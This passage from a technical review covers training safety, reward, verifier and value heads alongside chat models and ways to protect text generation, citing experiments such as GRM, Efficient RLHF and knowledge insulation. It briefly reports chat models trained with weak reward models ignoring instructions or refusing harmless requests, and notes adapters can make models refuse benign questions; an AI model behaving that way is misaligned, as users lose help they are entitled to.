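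Elazar and Goldberg tried larger heads, a stronger reversed gradient and several heads at once. With five heads, the new classifier's accuracy on dialect fell to 54.8%, but no method removed the information completely. With the strongest gradient, the network could no longer classify sentiment.

Removing a concept from a chat model's hidden states would be drastic, since the model may need to recognize harm to refuse.

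### Rewarding the model for a probe's reading

Training a head to be accurate on fixed labels is different from rewarding a model when a probe gives a particular reading. The reward pushes the reading in one direction, and the model can move it that way by writing different text.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses such readings to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open chat model from Google. One set of probes finds factual claims in a reply and estimates how likely each is to be false. The model then reconsiders the claims flagged as likely false and can keep, retract or correct them. Another set of probes estimates how likely a retraction or correction is to have solved the problem, and reinforcement learning rewards the model when this estimate is high. The reward also depends on whether the text is readable and on topic.

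These reward probes use the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. Changes to the trained model's hidden states can therefore affect the reward only by changing the text it writes. In PreSafe, by contrast, the head's loss acts directly on the hidden states, and any change in the text is a consequence.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of these 58 points, 35 came from placing the corrections in the reply, which also made the rest of the text more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its ordinary writing. It made about as many claims per reply as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't become less specific. Most of its scores on ten general tests changed by less than a point, though MMLU fell from 69.2% to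 67.2%.

When Prasad and colleagues used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, the success rates were essentially the same with the trained model's hidden states as with the original model's. The features the probes use therefore seem to have persisted through 360 steps of reinforcement learning, although they caution that more training might change the result.

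## Reward, verifier and value heads in language models

Besides safety heads, developers train other small heads on language models. A reward head scores a reply's quality, a verifier head estimates whether a solution is correct, and a value head predicts the reward that an unfinished reply will earn. Researchers have trained reward and verifier heads both with and without a generation loss on the same backbone, and comparing the results shows what that loss preserves. Work on value heads shows how a second loss can disrupt a model that is still learning to generate text.

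### The pairwise loss of a reward head

A reward head is usually a linear layer that turns the hidden state at the end of a reply into a single number, r = w·h + b. The training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. If r_c is the score of the chosen reply and r_r the score of the rejected one, the loss is

L_reward = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used this loss to train models that score summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers built each one by adding a randomly initialized head to a model that could already write summaries.

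Let p = σ(r_c − r_r), which is the predicted probability that the chosen reply is the better one. The gradients at the two hidden states are

∂L_reward/∂h_c = −(1 − p)w, ∂L_reward/∂h_r = (1 − p)w

Training therefore pushes the chosen reply's hidden state along w and the rejected reply's in the opposite direction, with equal strength. If the scores are 1 and 0.5, p is 0.62 and each push is 0.38 times w. Scores of 11 and 10.5 would give the same loss, so the loss doesn't set their overall level. A safety head needs a threshold between "safe" and "unsafe", so its loss has to set that level too.

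Training on pairs partly protects against entanglement, because whatever the two replies share cancels out of the update to a linear backbone, as with matched safe and unsafe requests. For example, if both replies are about chemistry, the head can't learn from them that chemistry is bad. But it can still learn to reward any feature that tends to differ between chosen and rejected replies, such as length. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people edited summaries to improve them, and some edits made the summary shorter. In those cases, the larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

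### Reward models that keep the language-model head

A reward model only has to return a score, so developers usually remove its language-model head and train without a generation loss. Nothing then protects features that the score doesn't need. Yang and colleagues kept the language-model head and trained both heads together, in a method they call GRM. The loss is

L = (1 − α)·L_reward + α·L_reg

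L_reg is a loss on text, and α is 0.01 in most experiments. This corresponds to λ = 99, the same ratio Obeso and colleagues used for their hallucination detector.

The real balance is less lopsided, because L_reg is not the usual average over tokens. The version that worked best is

L_reg = −log σ(β·log π(y_c|x))

where π(y_c|x) is the probability that the language-model head gives to the whole chosen reply y_c after prompt x, and β is 0.1. Since log π is never positive, the gradient of L_reg is between 0.05 and 0.1 times that of −log π. But log π is a sum over all the tokens in the reply. For a reply of 200 tokens, the gradient of L_reg is therefore 10 to 20 times that of the average loss per token, which puts λ between about 5 and 10 on the usual scale. This calculation also predicts that plain −log π should need an α about ten times smaller, and Yang and colleagues did get similar results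 from it with α = 0.001.

Most of the experiments trained LoRA adapters on Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model from Google, for two epochs. The training pairs came from a large collection called Unified-Feedback. Yang and colleagues tested each model on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two unfamiliar sets. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench set contains human preferences between chatbot replies. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%:

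| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | With text loss (GRM) | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss (GRM) | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
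| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With text loss (GRM) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

This task required changing the model's features. The frozen model's accuracy on familiar pairs rose by less than two points with 50 times as much data, even though its head had a hidden layer. Ordinary fine-tuning gained six points from the same data. Gemma's original hidden states apparently contained little more about people's preferences than a small head could learn from 8,000 pairs.

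Unrestrained changes to the backbone also did some harm. With 8,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning beat the frozen backbone on familiar data but scored 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment, as the theory of feature distortion predicts. This is weak evidence by itself, because HHH-Alignment has only about 220 pairs, so the gap amounts to roughly eight of them, and MT-Bench showed no such gap. With 40,000 pairs or more, ordinary fine-tuning did better than the frozen backbone on all three tests.

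The text loss helps much more consistently. It improved all nine scores over ordinary fine-tuning, by 1.1 to 8.4 points, and always helped most on HHH-Alignment. GRM's reward head also had a hidden layer, while the ordinary model's head was linear. The larger head probably doesn't explain the improvement, because GRM did worse on the unfamiliar tests when Yang and colleagues set α to zero. With 400,000 pairs, a version of GRM with a linear head also beat the ordinary model on RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, by 71.5% to 68.2%.

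An α of 0.1 was too high and lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar tests. When trained on 400,000 pairs, an ensemble of three ordinary reward models scored close to GRM, and slightly higher on MT-Bench (73.7), but with 40,000 pairs it scored well below GRM on HHH-Alignment (72.2).

### Whether the text loss preserves features or adds information

L_reg trains the language-model head to generate the replies that people preferred. These replies contain information about preferences, so GRM might do better because it learns more from each pair, rather than because it keeps old features intact.

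An experiment by Yang and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They replaced the chosen replies in L_reg with an equal number of samples of general text, such as web pages and books, which contain no information about which reply people preferred. With 400,000 preference pairs, this version scored 79.2 on HHH-Alignment and kept 5.8 of GRM's 6.4 points of improvement. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5 and kept 4.2 of 8.4 points. Preserving general features therefore seems to account for most of the benefit when preference data are plentiful and about half when they are scarcer. The estimate of half may be too low, because general text is less like the test data than chat replies are.

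Yang and colleagues tried adding a loss that raises the scores of chosen replies, but it didn't work as a substitute. With 40,000 pairs, the model scored 70.0 on HHH-Alignment, compared with 70.3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

On the larger Mistral-7B, adding the text loss raised the reward model's average RewardBench accuracy from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000 preference pairs, and from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000. Most of the gain with less data came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with 40,000 pairs but changed little with 400,000, from 86.7% to 86.3%. These results suggest that the text loss preserves abilities that the preference data doesn't cover well, and that 400,000 pairs covered safety well enough.

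The better features also made the reward model harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues used each reward model to train a separate chat model by reinforcement learning, then had GPT-4o compare the chat models' replies to 100 prompts. When the reward models were built on Gemma, GPT-4o preferred the chat model trained with GRM 68 times and the one trained with the ordinary reward model 27 times. In some of the published examples, ordinary reward models led the chat model to ignore instructions or to refuse harmless requests.

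These experiments all test the reward head's scores. They show that a generation loss helps the head, but they don't test whether the head makes the generated text worse.

### Verifiers and scores computed from vocabulary tokens

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had already found in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that a language-modeling loss helps a classifier. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 school math problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labeled each solution by whether its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict this label after every token of a solution. To answer a new problem, the first model writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one with the highest verifier score.

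The verifier hardly needs a head of its own. It takes the language-model head's score for one reserved token in the vocabulary, multiplies it by a learned number g and adds another, c:

s = g·(u_v·h) + c

Here u_v is the reserved token's row in the output matrix U. This is a linear head with w = g·u_v, so its error pushes the hidden state along u_v. The rows for all other tokens can still predict text.

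Cobbe and colleagues trained the verifier on the sum of the label loss and the language-modeling loss (λ = 1). They found that adding the language-modeling loss was "a strict improvement" over training on the labels alone. They argue that learning how solutions are written should also help the verifier tell good ones from bad ones. This agrees with the GRM results, although the task, the model family and the weight on the text loss all differed.

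They nevertheless used separate models to write and to judge solutions, to avoid overfitting the generator. When they trained the generator for more than a few epochs, its solutions became less varied, and the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts was correct fell sharply, so they stopped after two epochs. The verifier's schedule would have been far too long for a generator. It used equal amounts of ordinary text (the original solutions) and labeled solutions, and each problem had 100 labeled solutions, so one pass through the labels repeated each original solution about 100 times. A verifier trained this way would probably write poor solutions even if the classifier's gradient did no harm.

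The same problem could affect a safety head if a developer has many more labeled requests than good replies. Repeating the replies to balance the two losses would make the model memorize them. Cobbe and colleagues say combining the generator and the verifier should be possible in principle.

They also found that a verifier that made only one prediction per solution soon overfitted, while one that made a prediction at every token improved for longer. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, largely closed the gap. A safety head trained on a single label per request may need similar regularization.

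*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* also computes its score from vocabulary tokens, but uses ordinary words. Its reward is the logarithm of the odds of "safe" against "unsafe". With one token for each word, and leaving aside normalization, this equals

log(π_safe / π_unsafe) = (u_safe − u_unsafe)·h

The score is again linear in h, but w is now the difference between two rows of U that the model also uses to write text. Moving h along w therefore changes the relative odds of the two corresponding words, whereas a separate head could in principle use a direction that has no effect on the language-model head's output. Training pushes h directly only at the verdict's position, so other text changes only through the shared weights.

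The model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learns through these tokens to classify a reply as safe or unsafe under a written policy and to rank the same conversation under stricter and more lenient versions of that policy. An ablation suggests that the two tasks are compatible. Adding the strict and lenient pairs raised accuracy on one ranking test from 58.3% to 76.2%. It also raised F1 on three of four classification tests by 1.2 to 2.4 points and lowered it on the fourth by 0.9. The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because it removed only these pairs and kept the ranking loss, which still trained the model on other pairs.

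### Text written by a model with a reward head

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, give the most direct evidence on text quality. To save memory, they trained one model both to write replies and to score them. Its training loss was the next-token loss on the preferred reply plus γ times the pairwise reward loss, usually with γ = 0.1. They also fine-tuned a model of the same size on the preferred replies alone, then used GPT-4 to grade 500 replies from each model on each dataset.

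Their tests used Llama-7B on four datasets and OPT-1.3B, an older and smaller model, on two. The table gives each version's average win rate against the other versions in the study, counting a tie as half a win. The last two rows show the joint model after reinforcement learning with a value head:

| Version | Llama-7B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on text only | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| Trained on text and reward | 48.5% | 43.5% |
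| Joint model after reinforcement learning, one shared adapter | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Joint model after reinforcement learning, separate adapters | 55.5% | 52.3% |

Adding the reward head to Llama-7B made no visible difference to its text. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the joint model's replies slightly more often on three datasets and slightly less often on the fourth. For OPT-1.3B, the joint model was clearly worse, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two datasets. The text-only model won 52.2% of comparisons and lost 36.6% on that dataset, and won 45.0% and lost 44.0% on the other.

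Santacroce and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the capacity for both tasks. This is plausible and fits Arora and colleagues' guess that the small rise in DIRECTOR's perplexity would disappear in larger models. But the joint and text-only OPT models also had different learning rates. On the dataset with the large gap, the joint model's rate was 50 times higher, so the reward loss may not be responsible for its worse text.

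Perplexity would not have revealed the problem, because it was lower for the joint OPT model than for the text-only model on both datasets (1.66 versus 1.71 and 1.72 versus 2.00). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token of a held-out reply given the correct preceding tokens. When the model writes its own reply, its early mistakes affect everything that follows, so low perplexity on held-out replies is only a partial check on a joint model's text.

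The jointly trained reward head was more accurate than a separate reward model in five of six comparisons. The largest gain was for Llama-7B on a collection of assistant conversations, where accuracy rose from 76.8% to 85.5%.

### Value heads and interference

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply and receives a reward for it. Training then makes the reply's tokens more likely if the reward was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. A value head can supply the expected reward by predicting the final reward R from the hidden state h at each token, using V = w·h + b. A common loss for this prediction is ½(V − R)². The model that writes is called the policy or actor, and the model that predicts the reward is called the critic.

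The value loss has gradient (V − R)w at the hidden state. This has the same form as the classifier's gradient, (p − y)w, but p − y is never larger than 1 in magnitude, while V − R can be any size. If a value head predicts 0 when the reward is 20, its gradient at the hidden state is 20 times as large as that of a confidently wrong classifier with the same w.

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) describes the benefits and drawbacks of sharing a network between the policy and the value function. Each loss can use features that the other has trained. But the developer has to choose a relative weight for the losses, and one may interfere with the other at any weight. Sharing also more or less forces both losses to use the same data the same number of times, although the value function usually benefits from more repetition than the policy.

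They tested these ideas on 16 video games. Sharing features was important in these games, so the value gradient improved the features that the policy used. Their method kept this benefit but applied the two losses at different times. In the first phase, the value gradient did not reach the policy's network. After every 32 rounds, a second phase trained the policy's network through an added value head while keeping the policy's outputs close to what they had been. The method learned faster than ordinary joint training in nearly every game. Running the second phase too often made results worse, which suggests that the value gradient disturbed the policy each time. A version with a single network and a stop-gradient in the first phase did almost as well as one with two networks.

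Noise in one task's gradient can interfere with another task even when the two gradients don't point in opposite directions. *DNA* (2022) trained small networks on two artificial tasks and added increasing amounts of noise to the first. At high noise levels, performance on the second task fell when the tasks shared layers, but not when each had its own network. Inconsistent labels on borderline requests could add similar noise to a safety head's training.

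Training a value head jointly is riskier for a pretrained language model than for a game-playing network that starts from random weights, because it can damage what the model has already learned. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a separate transformer for the value function to keep its updates from "partially destroying the pretrained policy" early in training. An ablation supported this choice, but the separate network started from the reward model's weights, so its advantage may also have come from better early predictions.

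In a second comparison, Santacroce and colleagues trained Llama-7B with reinforcement learning, giving the policy and the value head either one shared LoRA adapter or separate ones. With the shared adapter, the model's text was slightly worse than before training, while separate adapters raised its win rate by seven points. Training with the shared adapter was unstable and took several attempts to set up. On one dataset the model learned to repeat its answers, although this also happened with ordinary reinforcement learning on two separate models. Two adapters have twice as many trainable weights as one, so interference may not explain the whole gap. OPT-1.3B's text improved even with the shared adapter, but less than with separate ones.

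### What recent reinforcement learning does with the value head

Recent work on language models mostly prevents the value loss from updating the policy's weights. Many current methods have no value head and instead estimate the expected reward by averaging the rewards of several replies to the same prompt. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) trains a value model in advance and freezes it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) keeps the critic's language-model head so that the critic can write out its reasoning before giving a value. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains a navigation system for dark industrial sites, shares a backbone between the policy and the value head but puts a stop-gradient before the value head. The stated reason is that the value loss can interfere with the policy, particularly while the head is still adjusting to the scale of the rewards.

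*S3AC* (2026) describes a different problem early in training. Because a new head usually has small weights, the gradient that enters the backbone can be far smaller than the gradient on the head. Many training programs clip the gradient, limiting its total length, often to 1, by scaling every part down by the same factor. If the head's gradient has length 50 and the backbone's has length 0.5, clipping divides both by about 50 and leaves the backbone with 0.01. *S3AC* therefore raises the limit for the critic to 10.

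This matters for a safety head because joint training usually clips the two losses' gradients together. If a new safety head has a large gradient, clipping would then shrink the generation gradient too, even when the two don't conflict. AdamW partly reverses this by rescaling updates, and clipping the head's gradient separately would avoid it. Because w starts small, the first gradients a new head sends into the backbone can also be small even when its errors are large.

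Predicting value may not require sending the value gradient into the backbone. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used a linear regression to predict how often the policy would succeed on a prompt, based on its hidden states and measures of its uncertainty about each token. In tests on four models, the largest with 120 billion weights, the regression was often more accurate than a separate critic as large as the policy. The comparison somewhat favored the regression, because the regression used the policy's written reasoning and the critic did not. During reinforcement learning, Choi and colleagues updated the regression at every step to keep up with the changing backbone, but did not train the backbone on the value loss. The resulting models did better across math, coding and four other areas than models trained with a leading method that has no critic.

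A frozen backbone was enough here but not for the reward models that Yang and colleagues trained. A model's hidden states already seem to encode a good estimate of whether it will solve a problem, but less about which of two replies a person would prefer. Detecting plainly worded harm is closer to the first task, since simple probes on frozen chat models already do it well, but detecting adversarial requests may be closer to the second.

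### Applying these results to a safety head

The benefit of a generation loss to the classifier is the finding that carries over best, since it held for reward heads and verifiers, with different models and very different loss weights. A developer who trains a safety head together with a chat model can therefore expect the generation loss to improve the head's accuracy on unfamiliar requests, especially with few labels.

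The loss weights don't carry over to a deployed generator, because Yang and colleagues chose α to make the reward score accurate. Any damage to the language-model head wouldn't have mattered to them. The text matters more in a deployed generator, so the best λ is probably much lower than theirs.

Reward heads also put more sustained pressure on the backbone than safety heads, because preferences are harder to predict. Suppose a reward head is 73% confident in every choice and right 73% of the time, about the accuracy of the best models in the table. The average size of its error is then 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.39. For a safety head that is 99% confident and right 99% of the time, the figure is 0.02. With the same λ and w, the reward head pushes about 20 times as hard at these accuracies. If a seven-billion-parameter model can learn a reward head without writing worse text, it could probably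 also learn a safety head on plainly worded requests.

A reward head usually reads the end of a finished reply, after which the model has no more text to write. If a safety head reads the last token of the prompt, however, training it directly changes the hidden state that produces the first word of the reply.

Value heads are a less exact comparison for a safety head because their targets change as the policy improves, their errors have no upper limit, and reinforcement learning is noisy. A safety head has fixed labels and bounded errors, so it should interfere less than a value head at the same loss weight. This advantage would shrink if the developer trained the safety head during reinforcement learning, because the model's replies and their correct labels would change from step to step.

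## Ways to limit the change to the backbone

A developer who wants an accurate classifier and an unchanged chat model can either keep the classifier's gradient out of the weights that generate text, or let it in and limit its effects. Obeso and colleagues tried both on the same task, hallucination detection, with the same kind of head, so their results show most clearly how much each option weakens detection and changes the text.

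### A hallucination detector with and without adapters

Claude, Anthropic's language model, produced the detector's labels by searching the web for the names, dates and citations in a set of long replies and marking each one as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, so labeling errors limit how well any detector can score.

Obeso and colleagues attached a linear head to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained either the head alone or the head together with LoRA adapters. When training the adapters, they also tried adding next-token loss or a KL penalty to the detection loss, with the weights of the two terms adding up to 1.

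For one token position, the KL divergence between the new model and the original is

KL = Σ π_new(x)·log(π_new(x) / π_old(x))

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. It is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. Obeso and colleagues averaged it over the original model's replies to 750 prompts. They also had GPT-4.1 compare each version's replies with the original model's, where a win rate of 50% means the two are equally good, and they measured accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU:

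| Version | Detection AUC | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 0.854 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, detection loss only | 0.894 | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, next-token loss at 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Adapters, next-token loss at 0.5 | 0.888 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% |
| Adapters, KL penalty at 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% |
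| Adapters, KL penalty at 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

In the second row, the detection loss was the only loss, so the classifier's gradient caused the whole change. The model's MMLU score fell by 7.5 points, and its replies became clearly worse. This is some of the most direct evidence that a classifier head can damage a generator, although a developer would rarely train a chat model this way.

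The KL penalty at 0.5 prevented nearly all of this damage and kept about 90% of the gain in detection. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported details, the frozen probe caught 59% of the invented ones and a detector with adapters caught 68%. The adapters also raised the AUC by about 0.04 on medical questions and math problems that the detector had not trained on.

The win rate of 52.8% doesn't show that the KL penalty improved the model. At a weight of 0.9999, the detection loss has almost no effect on training, so the new model should be nearly identical to the original. Yet it won only 46.3% of comparisons, with a 90% confidence interval of 44.3% to 48.8%. Differences of three or four points may therefore be due to chance, but the fall to 35.9% is much too large to be noise.

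The AUC figures are also limited because Obeso and colleagues tested every detector on text that the original model had written. In use, a model with active adapters writes its own text, and its hallucinations may be easier or harder to detect.

### Why the KL penalty worked better than next-token loss

At a weight of 0.5, the KL divergence was 13 times as high with next-token loss as with the KL penalty. Part of this difference is expected, because the penalty directly minimizes KL divergence. But the KL penalty also gave a better win rate and slightly better detection.

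The gradients help explain the difference. Averaged over many examples of the same context, the next-token loss has the gradient Uᵀ(π − q) at the last layer, where q is the fraction of times each token follows that context in the training text. Next-token loss therefore moves the model's probabilities toward q, even when the original model's probabilities were different. The KL penalty has zero gradient at the original model, so it only resists changes that something else causes.

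In this experiment, q differed from the original probabilities even for text the model had written itself. The researchers sampled the replies at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favors likely tokens. If the model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, sampling at this temperature picks the first 98% of the time. Training on such text with next-token loss pushes 0.6 toward 0.98, and reaching 0.98 would produce a KL divergence of 0.43 at that position. The main detectors also trained on replies from four other models, whose wording Llama-3.1-8B would not have chosen.

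Raising the weight on next-token loss did not reliably lower the KL divergence and sometimes raised it, which Obeso and colleagues suggest is due to overfitting. The loss can still protect text quality. At a weight of 0.5 the model scored 72.1% on MMLU, slightly above the original, and at 0.99 it won 50.4% of comparisons. The KL penalty reaches similar quality with a much smaller weight, which leaves more weight for detection.

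### What a small KL divergence can hide

The hidden states changed even in the version with a KL divergence of 0.005. Its linear head had the same number of weights as the frozen probe, but its AUC was 0.036 higher. Unless the frozen probe was badly trained, the adapters must have made invented details easier to read from the hidden states while barely changing the next-token probabilities.

Even the text can change more than the average KL divergence suggests. If training raises the probability that a reply opens with a refusal from 1% to 60% and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is 2.09 at the first token but only 0.0042 when averaged over a 500-token reply. That average is below the 0.0046 that Obeso and colleagues measured for their recommended setting. Their win rate would reveal the change if the model refused most requests, but not if the refusals were limited to a type of request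 missing from the test, such as harmless chemistry questions.

A developer should separately report the KL divergence at the first token of the reply and the KL divergence on prompts close to the safety boundary. To check the features, the developer still needs probes for unrelated concepts and a comparison with a λ = 0 run.

### More cautious replies

When Obeso and colleagues moved the head to the last layer and used next-token loss at a weight of only 0.01, some replies became more cautious. For example, the original Llama-3.3-70B named the wrong match referee with full confidence. With the adapters, it still gave a wrong answer but added that it couldn't confirm it. It also said it couldn't solve an anagram for which the original model had invented a solution. A treatment plan for a patient with bipolar disorder became more careful about drugs and breastfeeding, but less detailed.

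One possible reason is that training a last-layer head directly changes the state that determines the next word. If w overlaps with the directions for words such as "but", detecting an invented name could also make the model more likely to qualify it. If the head is lower in the network, the remaining layers could remove this effect. Obeso and colleagues saw the change only with the head on the last layer.

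The evidence that replies became more cautious is a handful of selected examples, which Obeso and colleagues call anecdotal. They did not count how often this happened, or compare the replies with those from adapters trained on next-token loss alone. The added caution could also be a side effect of general damage to the model, since a similar setting with the head at its usual layer won only 34% of comparisons.

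Stopping a reply when the detector's score is high makes the model cautious in a way that is easier to measure. Obeso and colleagues tested this on short factual questions, using a KL-regularized detector and a threshold of 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Wrong answers fell by 83% and right answers by 55%.

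### Larger heads on a frozen backbone

A developer can freeze the backbone and still use a nonlinear head. In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) attached a head with several layers to the last hidden state of a chat model and trained it to flag harmful requests and replies, token by token. They used the chat model as a feature extractor and counted about 1% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning would need. The chat model's weights should therefore stay fixed, although the tests cover only classification.

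Detection on Llama-3.1-8B improved as the head grew. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three sets of requests and two sets of replies:

| Layers in the head | Trainable share of parameters | F1, requests | F1, replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 76.5% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 78.1% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 81.1% | 83.7% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 81.8% | 83.5% |

The standard head took 0.4 milliseconds per token, while the chat model took 48 to generate one, so extra layers add little time. But they can pick up accidental patterns in the training data more easily than a linear head can, so it is more important to test them on data from other sources.

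On Gemma-2-9B, Xuan and colleagues compared their head with WildGuard, a method that fine-tunes the whole model to write its verdicts. Their head scored 79.3% on requests and 84.3% on replies, against WildGuard's 77.1% and 82.9%. Both used the same source of training data, but WildGuard was trained on more of it and also learned to detect refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. It does show that good detection doesn't require fine-tuning the backbone. ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, was harder, and the heads on three Gemma models missed about a third of its harmful requests.

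*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) replaced the linear hallucination probe on a frozen Qwen2.5-7B with a small network. The AUC on long factual replies rose from 0.902 to 0.953, a gain of 0.051, which is close to the 0.056 that Obeso and colleagues gained from adapters on the same model. But the share of hallucinations caught at a false alarm rate of 10% rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%.

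The accuracy that Liang and Wang report for each probe matches its AUC to four digits, so one of the two columns is probably wrong. Obeso and colleagues also got a much lower AUC (0.838) from a linear probe on the same Qwen model, which suggests that the two teams scored their detectors differently. A larger head on Obeso and colleagues' frozen Llama model would be worth training, because it might recover much of the adapters' gain without changing the text.

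### Retrained layers and separate paths

If a larger head isn't enough, a developer can copy part of the backbone and train the copy. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested this for detecting requests about biological weapons. They retrained a copy of a large Claude model's last layer to complete a question about the request with "harmful" or "not". The classifier shares every earlier layer with the chat model, which still uses its original last layer to generate replies, so none of the chat model's weights change.

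They considered training the chat model itself as a classifier, but decided against it because it could have side effects on the model's performance. Doing so would also complicate an already complex training process and make the classifier harder to update. With a separate branch, a developer can retrain the classifier after a new attack appears without retesting the chat model.

Cunningham and colleagues found that retraining one layer worked about as well as using a separate classifier that takes a quarter as much compute to run as the chat model. They report that the retrained branch uses about 4% of the chat model's compute, though this figure is only illustrative because the real one is confidential. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. For this task, the earlier layers apparently already contained the information needed for classification.

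Linear probes use almost no compute. In tests, a probe that used the average hidden state did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a short dangerous passage in a long request has little effect on the average. Scoring each token and taking the highest value of a running average worked much better. It matched classifiers that used 2% to 9% as much compute as the chat model.

These results come from attacks aimed at other models and other classifiers. An attacker who targets the branch or the probe directly might do better, because both depend on the hidden states of the model under attack. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing against such direct attacks before anyone relies on the method.

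*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperanca and colleagues, 2024) generates text with the model's original weights and turns on low-rank adapters only when the same backbone is used for content moderation. Because the generator's own weights never change, the design rules out any loss of text quality. Elesedy and colleagues report that it adds 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than earlier guard models while keeping their accuracy. The smaller size is useful on phones with little memory.

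This saves memory more than computation. Adapters change the hidden states, so the moderation path can't reuse the ones computed for the reply, and the text must pass through the adapted layers a second time. Obeso and colleagues avoid this second pass by leaving their adapters on while the model generates text, which is why they need the KL penalty. If a developer can accept the extra computation, the same adapters could run on a separate path without the KL penalty. The detection AUC should then be the full 0.894, since Obeso and colleagues measured that figure on the original model's text.

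### Stop-gradient and knowledge insulation

A frozen backbone suits a finished chat model, but a developer who is still fine-tuning the model on text can use a stop-gradient instead. A linear head then computes

p = σ(w·sg(h) + b)

where sg returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The backbone receives exactly the updates it would get at λ = 0, provided that the developer doesn't clip the head's gradient together with the backbone's. The head has to keep adjusting as the hidden states change, so it is a good idea to train it a little longer after fine-tuning ends.

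The best evidence on stop-gradients comes from robotics. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds an "action expert" to a model pretrained on images and text. The action expert is a smaller network with new weights that outputs a robot's movements as continuous numbers. It attends to the backbone at every layer, so without a stop-gradient its error also flows back into the backbone at every layer.

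The action expert's gradient damaged what the backbone had learned. When a user told a robot to put a spoon in a bin, the earlier model, which was trained only on the action expert's loss, picked up a piece of trash instead. Models whose backbones received this gradient followed instructions less well when putting items in a drawer. The earlier model also needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level on a table-clearing task.

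Freezing the backbone led to a 0% success rate because pretraining on images and text had not given it the features needed to control a robot. Driess and colleagues solved this with a method they call knowledge insulation. They trained the backbone to predict the same movements, represented as tokens, with ordinary next-token loss, and placed a stop-gradient on the attention keys and values that the action expert takes from the backbone. *FineART* (2026) applies the chain rule to this design in its appendix and shows that the action expert's loss has exactly zero gradient with respect to the backbone.

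The stop-gradient doesn't account for all of the improvement. When Driess and colleagues also trained on general image and text data, models without a stop-gradient also followed instructions well. On one version of the table-clearing task, joint training without a stop-gradient performed about as well as the full method. General data seems to have protected the backbone much as a text loss protected Yang and colleagues' reward models. Still, *LabVLA* (2026) uses the full method for laboratory robots and reports that training the backbone directly on the action loss made its features less reliable. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), also describes the method, known as knowledge insulation, as a remedy for damage from untrained action experts.

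A safety head probably needs this second training signal less than a robot does, since a chat model already separates plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones. For adversarial requests, the equivalent would be training the model to refuse them in text while a head with a stop-gradient learns the labels. Safety training would then still change the backbone, but through the already well-trained language-model head rather than a new head with random weights.

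A stop-gradient protects a chat model's backbone from the classifier's loss only if it is placed where the head takes in the hidden state. In *FISHER*, Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2026) trained an image model with separate heads for a fish's body parts, its traits and its species. They put stop-gradients between the heads, so the species loss can't change the features inside the trait head, but all three losses still train the shared backbone.

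### Warming up the head

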